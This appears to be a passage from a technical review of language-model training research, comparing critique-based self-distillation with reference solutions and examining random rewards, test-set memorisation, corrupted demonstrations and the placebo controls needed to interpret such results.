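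*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that the critique scored 5.27 points higher than the reference solution and 16.11 higher than the reward. Both figures match Kara and Ersoy's paper, but the 5.27-point gap is only 19 more correct responses out of 360. Two problems that went from almost always wrong to almost always right could account for it. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each score, and they report no repeated runs. Robert and Qader warn that such choices inflate scores, and that one question changes the score on a 30-question test by more than three points.

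The 16-point lead over the reward is weak evidence about the form of feedback. The GRPO student had no access to worked solutions. It may also have trained for less time. At four problems per update, it would have seen each problem only about once by the last checkpoint in the comparison, though the paper reports seven passes for every method. Both self-distillation teachers also used thinking mode while the student answered directly, a pairing that can produce large gains even when the teacher sees no solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) trained a student of the same size with the same pairing, and showing the teacher the solution had no clear advantage over showing it only the problem. Kara and Ersoy didn't train a student with a thinking teacher that saw only the problem.

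### A critique that contains a solution

Comparing the critique with the reference solution is more informative, because both teachers used thinking mode. But these critiques contain much more than comments. In one example from the paper, the problem is to find how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student answers infinitely many integer solutions, which is correct for the question as worded. The reference solution counts only non-negative ones and gets 127. The critique marks the student's fourth step as wrong for ignoring that restriction, then works through the rest of the problem to reach 127.

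The critique therefore gives the teacher an unstated assumption, a full derivation and the answer. When an attempt is correct, the critique marks it correct and repeats it in full. So Kara and Ersoy were in effect comparing two worked solutions, one in the dataset's words and one mostly in the student's. Shrestha and Tessier later found that a solution from the student's own starting model can work better than the dataset's, even with no comments on an attempt.

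### Where each text changes the probabilities

To explain the critique's advantage, Kara and Ersoy measured how much each text changes the probability of the tokens the student wrote. For a token $y_t$ and extra text $c$, the change is

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the reference solution calculates 17 × 24 as 17 × 25 − 17, while the student starts with 17 × 20 = 340. The student might give "20" a probability of 0.7, and a teacher that has read the reference might give it 0.35. The log-probability then changes by ln 0.5, or −0.7, although the step is correct. If the teacher reads a critique that repeats the step instead, the probability might rise to 0.95 (a change of +0.3). If the student then writes 17 × 4 = 78, the same critique might lower the probability of "78" from 0.6 to 0.05 (a change of −2.5).

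The paper's plots of individual attempts show this pattern. The reference solution made almost every token less likely, even in a fully correct attempt. The critique made correct steps more likely and tokens after an error much less likely. When the student ran out of space before finishing, the critic wrote mostly new material, and the critique's effect resembled the reference solution's.

The pattern depends on what the critique copies from the student's attempt. When a critique marked a step correct without repeating it, the student's correct tokens became less likely. When it quoted the whole attempt and then corrected the error, even the wrong tokens became more likely. Kara and Ersoy suspect induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation. If they are right, the teacher is mostly repeating what the critique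 kept rather than judging the steps. That is useful when the critique keeps the right steps, but Kara and Ersoy didn't train students on the other two styles of critique, so it isn't clear that selective copying caused the gain in accuracy.

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) independently supports the idea that a reference solution also conveys a particular route and wording. It shows that replacing one valid reference with another can substantially change the teacher's probabilities for the same attempt. Averaging the teacher's predictions over several partial versions of the reference consistently worked better than using the full reference, so some of the problem can be fixed without a critic.

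### Finding errors by scoring and by writing

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the reference solution. A teacher that only assigns probabilities to the student's tokens never has to make that comparison, but a critic does, and it can pass the result to the teacher.

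They tested this on wrong attempts at logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. Language models marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers measured how much the extra text shifted the teacher's probabilities just after the first error, compared with after correct sentences in the same attempt. They subtracted the effect of a placebo, which was a reference solution or critique for another problem. A score of 0 means the text has no special effect at the error, and a score of 1 means the shift there is one standard deviation above the attempt's usual level. The table averages the scores for the three sets of problems.

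| Text shown to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The student's own critique | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The student and teacher were the same model in each column, and the critics also had a reference solution. GPT-5.2's critiques produced a large shift at errors, while the reference solution produced almost none. The student's own critiques closed only about a fifth to two fifths of the gap between those two shifts, so most of the effect depended on GPT-5.2's ability to use the solution, not just on having a critique.

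Small models are poor critics even when given the reference solution. Qwen3-1.7B quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in only 18% to 21% of its wrong attempts, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The attempts were about 500 sentences long and a critique could list up to five errors, so five quotes chosen at random would land that close to a single error about 11% of the time, and more often if there were several errors. In one critique, Qwen3-1.7B listed a line from its own instructions as one of the student's mistakes.

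Qiu and Agarwal found the same weakness in a different test. They showed Qwen3 models the reference solution and asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far. The models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the wrong attempts. But when they continued from a wrong attempt, they reached a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time. A model can evidently use a reference solution to get the right answer without detecting the student's mistake.

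GPT-5.2 was also one of the two models that had to confirm each marked error, which may have favoured its critiques. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ProcessBench, where people had labelled the first wrong step in each solution. GPT-5 wrote the critiques without seeing the labels. The shift at the error rose from 0.18 with the reference solution to 1.25 with the critique for one Qwen2.5 model, and from 0.27 to 0.80 for another. So the main result doesn't depend on GPT-5.2's judgments.

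However, a shift in token probabilities doesn't necessarily move the model toward a correction. For the second ProcessBench model, the critique made the student's tokens after an error slightly more likely. It made them less likely only when the researchers excluded tokens quoted in the critique, which again suggests copying.

Removing parts of the critiques had a similar result. With only GPT-5.2's quotes, Qwen3-1.7B's shift at errors was 0.78, nearly as large as with the full critique. But the drop in the probability of the student's own tokens, measured on the same kind of scale, shrank from 0.69 to 0.27. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, this drop disappeared. The quote mainly affects where the teacher changes its predictions, while the explanation affects how it changes them.

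Critiques also made the teacher more likely to predict words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but". The researchers counted how often such a word became the teacher's top prediction at positions where the extra text had a strong effect. On the logic puzzles, this happened at 23.9% of those positions after errors and 7.7% after correct sentences when the teacher had a critique, compared with 4.9% in both cases when it had the reference solution. The mathematics problems showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Critiques may therefore be less likely than full solutions to train students out of checking their work.

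### Training with critiques

Maniparambil and colleagues then trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on 300 puzzles with nine to eleven.

| Training signal | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO and critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4 |
| GRPO and reference solutions | 56.7 |
| GRPO, reference solutions and critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6 |
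| GRPO, reference solutions and the student model's critiques | 59.3 |

Critiques alone did no better than reference solutions, even though critiques produce a much larger shift at errors. They were applied more narrowly, however, to only 16 to 18 of the 128 attempts in each update, and within those only to the quoted sentence and the next 50 tokens. Critiques may therefore be more efficient per token, but the result also shows that a sharper signal at errors doesn't guarantee a better student.

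The last row is the best evidence in this experiment for a mechanism effect. A frozen copy of the student's starting model wrote the critiques from the same worked solutions that the teacher saw, so the critiques contained no outside knowledge. They still added 2.6 points to the result with reference solutions, two thirds of the 3.9 points that GPT-5 mini's critiques added. But 2.6 points is about eight puzzles, the paper gives no margin of error, and accuracy on puzzles of the original size fell slightly, from 74.5% to 73.5%.

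The critiques also came with an extra penalty on part of each wrong attempt, and this penalty might help even if the critic chose that part badly. Maniparambil and colleagues used placebo critiques when they measured the teacher's probabilities, but not in training. A training run that penalised a random sentence from each wrong attempt would show how much the critic's choice matters.

Extra attempts can also make critiques look better than they are. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference solution with a diagnosis of the student's error by a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 44.2 on three competitions, compared with 40.3 when trained with the reference solution. But the method also has the student continue from each repaired step, and uses the diagnosis only if the student then reaches the right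 answer. Without that check, the average was 40.6, one more correct response out of 360 than with the reference solution. Most of the gain therefore came from testing and selecting the repairs.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Evolving Errors*, provide further evidence that the critic doesn't have to be stronger than the student. Their critic reads the reference solution and writes advice on the student's latest error, and a filter removes advice that reveals the final answer. In mathematics, the method beat ordinary self-distillation and the other baselines whether the student or a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the advice. But the method also gives the student up to three retries and trains only on the part of the attempt around the error, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gain.

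### What the comparisons leave open

The critic differs from a teacher with the reference solution in at least five ways.

| Possible source of the advantage | Comparison that could test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The critic knows more | Use the student's starting model as the critic | The shift at errors is much smaller, but two thirds of the added training gain remains |
| Any critique-like text helps | Use a critique of another problem | It doesn't explain the shift at errors, but its effect on training is unknown |
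| The critique uses the student's wording | Use a repaired solution with no comments | Untested |
| The critic does extra computation | Have the critic write another text of the same length | Untested |
| The critic has read the whole attempt | Show the whole attempt to the teacher with the reference solution | Untested in these experiments |

Critic strength remains a serious confound in Kara and Ersoy's result. Their critic, QwQ-32B, is almost 20 times the size of the student, and they kept only problems that it could solve, so it could explain steps that the reference solution skipped. Their 5-point advantage could come from the critic's knowledge, the critique format, or both, because the two changed together.

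Maniparambil and colleagues' self-critic avoids most of this problem, but some of it remains in the mathematics measurements. The smaller critics tended to mistake the dataset's long solutions for a second student attempt, so they received a cleaner derivation than the teacher did. On the logic puzzles, the critic and teacher used the same derivations.

Computation is harder to treat as only a confound, because a critic may need it to compare the attempt with the solution, and that comparison makes the critique useful. The self-critic wrote only about 175 tokens per critique, which added 6% to the time per update, so extra computation is unlikely to explain its gain. GPT-5 mini used about 3,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The relevant control is a critic that uses the same amount of computation for something else, such as summarising the reference solution.

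A critic also has hindsight. The teacher predicts each token from the attempt so far, whereas the critic has read the whole attempt, and Maniparambil and colleagues also tell it that the final answer is wrong. The two teachers therefore don't have the same information at each token, even when both texts come from the same reference solution. Hindsight doesn't always help, since Hübotter and colleagues got worse results when they showed the teacher the whole attempt in advance.

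The existing placebo, a critique of another problem, removes the relevant mathematics as well as the fit to the student's mistake. A stricter test would use a critique of a different wrong attempt at the same problem. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the student gets 17 × 4 wrong while another attempt gets 17 × 20 wrong. The same model could critique both attempts from the same reference solution, at the same length, and give the answer 408 in both. One version of the student would train with the critique of its own attempt, and another with the critique of the other attempt.

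Both versions should also train on the same attempts and the same tokens. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the choice of attempts and tokens rather than the critique's content. If the matching critique still worked better, the reason would be its fit to the student's mistake. If the two worked equally well, the useful part would be the solution that both critiques contain.

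## Random rewards and corrupted demonstrations

An experimenter can remove all information from a reward by setting it with a coin toss for each attempt. If the student still improves, the improvement can't have come from information in the reward. It is hard to write a critique with no useful content, because even a critique of the wrong problem contains some mathematics.

### Rewards from a coin toss

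Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with a series of worse rewards. The table shows how much each reward added to the model's MATH-500 score, which was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer is the untrained model's most common one | 27.1 |
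| Incorrect | Its answer matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a coin toss penalises right attempts as often as it rewards them. The gain therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded attempts happening to be right. The model also eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was anywhere from 0.1% to 70%.

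Only the random reward is a true placebo. The format reward teaches the model to put its answer where a grader will look. The incorrect reward depends on the answer key, because Shao and colleagues used the key to find training problems where the majority vote was wrong. This reward may also be quite informative, since a label that is always reversed has as much mutual information with correctness as the true label. Shao and colleagues also suspect that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so that the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

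The same rewards did much less for other model families. Two OLMo2 models improved significantly only with true rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the random reward added 10.2 points and the true reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

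### A habit from pretraining

According to Shao and colleagues, the model improved because training strengthened a habit it already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It couldn't run the code, so it also predicted the output. For 17 × 24, it might write a line of code that multiplies the two numbers and then write 408 as the result. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, which doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

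To test whether code contributed to the improvement, they made the model begin every response with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without training, which is 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code isn't the whole explanation. Rewarding incorrect answers worked just as well on MATH-500 when responses containing Python earned no reward, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model that never wrote code on two kinds of reasoning task.

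Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, above the 70.8% reached with random rewards. The model's starting score is evidently a poor measure of its ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat the improvement a better prompt gives without training before anyone credits RL with better reasoning.

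### How noise can push in one direction

Shao and colleagues argue that rewards and penalties don't cancel out in GRPO, even when they are equally likely for every response, because of a safety feature called clipping. GRPO makes several updates on each batch of attempts. Clipping stops rewards from raising a token's probability further once it is more than 20% above its starting value, and stops penalties from lowering it further once it is more than 20% below.

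Between these limits, random rewards and penalties cancel on average. Above the upper limit only penalties count, and below the lower limit only rewards do. If a token's probability started at 0.5, training therefore pushes it back down when it rises above 0.6 and back up when it falls below 0.4. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 has any effect and the average push is upward. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

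When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs of the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than this ratio is, because the ordinary signal averages zero under random rewards, whereas a small bias from clipping can add up.

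Chen and colleagues propose that a strong model loses less from random rewards. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, true rewards would give the correct attempts a total advantage of 1.75. Random rewards reduce that to zero on average, a loss of 1.75. If only 8 attempts are correct, the loss is 4. This explains why a strong model loses little when random rewards replace true ones. It doesn't explain why the model improves, because the correct attempts have an average advantage of zero under random rewards in both cases.

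In their experiments, the effect also appeared outside Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although its training later collapsed without clipping.

### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer test. It completed six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025, which fits the finding that random rewards produced smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

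They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. True rewards steadily improved the model until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

This is good evidence that memorisation inflates the effect on MATH-500, but the two tests differ in other ways. The new problems are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so a better choice of method may not help much. The true reward also gave partial credit for answers close to the right one, while the random reward did not. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't only recalling answers. But it stopped writing code when they reworded the problems, which suggests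 it relied on recognising the type of question.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems as they trained it with incorrect rewards, but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer together. Llama and OLMo models got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced Qwen's recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower its score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there.

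However, they counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also start getting a problem right because it now writes code or finishes its answer properly. On LiveMathBench, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

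### Random rewards on clean problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, so memorisation can't explain their results. They prove that a coin-toss reward has zero mutual information with correctness, given the problem and the training so far. Intuitively, replacing the answer key with a different one wouldn't change the training at all.

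A checkpoint from early in pretraining barely improved with either true or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, when the model solved 2.5% of the problems, true rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. The developers then trained the model on a smaller, higher-quality set of texts. Early in this stage, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

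Four of the eight runs accounted for the average gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect also varied widely between checkpoints. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 at only three. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain with the finished OLMo2 model.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of the student separately from that of the attempts it trains on. They took one checkpoint from just before the switch to better texts and one from just after, and trained both on the same recorded attempts with the same random rewards. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs.

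| Attempts written by | Earlier checkpoint trained | Later checkpoint trained |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint learned more than the earlier one from either set of attempts. Splitting the 13.1-point difference between the smallest and largest gains by the earlier method gives 3.9 points for the student, 2.3 for the attempts and 6.9 for their interaction. These averages are rough, because single runs ended as high as 80.0%. But contrary to what Chen and colleagues' account would suggest, the quality of the attempts can't be the whole explanation, because both students saw the same ones.

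The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, but no run got above 23% without it. A reward with no information can apparently help a model consistently use an approach already specified in the prompt.

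The best-run figures overstate what training can achieve without an answer key, because picking the best of 32 runs requires one. Mao and colleagues' definition of training without correctness information rules out such selection, so the averages are the better measure.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of these gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The explanations are also compatible, since random rewards may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which could be writing code, recalling an answer or following instructions more carefully.

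### Corrupted demonstrations

In SFT, the equivalent of a random reward is a demonstration with corrupted content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They also corrupted the solutions in various ways and trained a new model on each version. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

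| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the untrained model, which doesn't match its four scores.)

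Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters much more than its content. Solutions with wrong answers still produced about three quarters of the full gain, and most of the shortfall came from three problems on AIME 2024. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, even though every step was still there and the final write-up was correct.

The order of the steps is also task information, because it shows how to solve the problem. If "17 × 20 = 340" is changed to "13 × 20 = 940", the reader can still see that the method is to split one number and multiply the parts. Moving the final addition to the beginning makes the method hard to follow, even though the numbers are right. A 32-billion-parameter model that already scored 84.8% on MATH-500 had little to learn about arithmetic and perhaps more to learn about how to organise a long solution. The experiment shows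 which information this model needed, but it doesn't show that information was unimportant.

Replacing digits at random also removes less information than it appears to. Suppose each replacement digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. With 70% of the digits replaced, a digit is correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. The correct digit is still about five times as common as any other, so a student that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, each has probability 0.1, and the best a student can do on the training data is write random numbers. This would explain why the score falls so sharply between 70% and 100%.

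### Reasoning for the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, corrupted the content more thoroughly. They trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm explored it, and the correct path. A program can check every line of such a record, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary language.

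For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so the reasoning was unrelated to the problem. These models did about as well as those trained on matching records, and did better on an unfamiliar kind of maze. Models trained on matching records did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. GRPO then made their answers more accurate without making their records more valid.

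These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that breaking the logic of a solution was very damaging, but the experiments differed in two ways. A swapped record is still a coherent search of another maze, whereas shuffling a solution makes it incoherent. The maze models had also never learned to reason in any other way, so the damaged examples had no existing skill to disrupt.

Swapping the records removes their information about the particular maze, but they still show what a search looks like, and every example still contains the correct path. The reasoning may help just by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. That would be an effect of the mechanism, and a control with filler text of the same length could test for it. The result resembles the finding that an unrelated algebra solution can be useful to a self-distillation teacher.

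### Shuffling a teacher's probabilities

Researchers were already using placebos in distillation before language models made the method popular. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) trained a series of classifiers, each on the predictions of the one before. A popular explanation for why distillation works was that the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers contain "dark knowledge" about which categories are similar. The paper tests whether this is true or whether the probabilities just give more weight to some training examples.

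Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for lynx, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for lorry. The control keeps the 0.90 for cat and shuffles the rest, so lorry might get 0.07 and lynx 0.01. This preserves the teacher's confidence but removes the information that cats look more like lynxes than lorries. If students learn equally well from both versions, their gains can't depend on knowing which categories are similar.

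The same control would suit on-policy distillation. An experimenter could keep the teacher's most probable next token and its probability, and shuffle the probabilities of the other tokens. This would show whether the student learns from the teacher's whole distribution or only from the top token and its probability.

### What a placebo can show

A gain from a placebo, such as random rewards, shows that a student can improve without new information about the task, but not that the real information is useless. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, true rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones, or 26% of the full gain. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, they added 75.2 points more, or 95% of the full gain. The value of the information depends on the student and the test, so neither percentage is a general estimate.

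Even for one student, subtracting the placebo's gain can be misleading. Shao and colleagues found that when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on true rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in plain language. With random rewards, the share kept rising. The two students had therefore learned different things, which the 7.7-point gap between their scores doesn't show. A test that both students can do well on will understate how much they differ. In the 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

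Random digits did harm, as did the critiques of other problems in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the real signal with a harmful placebo overstates the signal's benefit. Comparing the placebo with an untrained model as well shows whether the placebo was neutral.

A signal that is supposed to carry no information can still help, and one reason may be that it is often correct. *TR-ICRL* (2026) put messages about rewards into a model's prompt instead of using them for training. Spurious messages worked less well than messages based on the model's majority answer, but better than no messages. The paper suggests that on problems the model nearly always gets wrong, a message saying it failed is usually true and leads it to reconsider its answer.

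### Four controls

In their review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader propose four controls to separate a real signal from an artefact.

| Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the teacher empty or random information | The training procedure causes the gain, whatever the teacher reads |
| Use the same amount of computation | The method simply had more computing time |
| Compare older and newer tests | The model had memorised the older test |
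| Repeat the experiment outside the Qwen family | The gain depends on how Qwen models were pretrained |

They cite a comparison that shows why the first control is necessary. A student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, when its stronger teacher saw no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher saw only the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints about each step. Seeing only the answer made the teacher worse. Without the 63.0 baseline, readers could assume that the answer had helped and that the hints had added almost 12 points on top of that.

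Comparing methods at equal computing time instead of an equal number of steps can change their ranking, because some methods take longer per step. Robert and Qader report that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, one step of self-distillation took 20.6 seconds and one step of GRPO took 11.2 seconds.

The test for memorisation works best when the gain from random rewards is compared with the gain from true ones. A newer benchmark may be harder, which should shrink the gains from every reward. If the gain from random rewards shrinks much more than the gain from true ones, as it did in Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, memorisation is a more likely reason.

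One model from another family may not be enough for the fourth control, because the OLMo-2 checkpoints differed so much from one another. Robert and Qader also ask for several runs and confidence intervals, since two runs of the same model on a small competition test can differ by up to 15 points. For reinforcement learning, the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a baseline.

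None of the four controls checks how much the source of the feedback knows, so a critique could pass all four and still work better only because its author was better informed.
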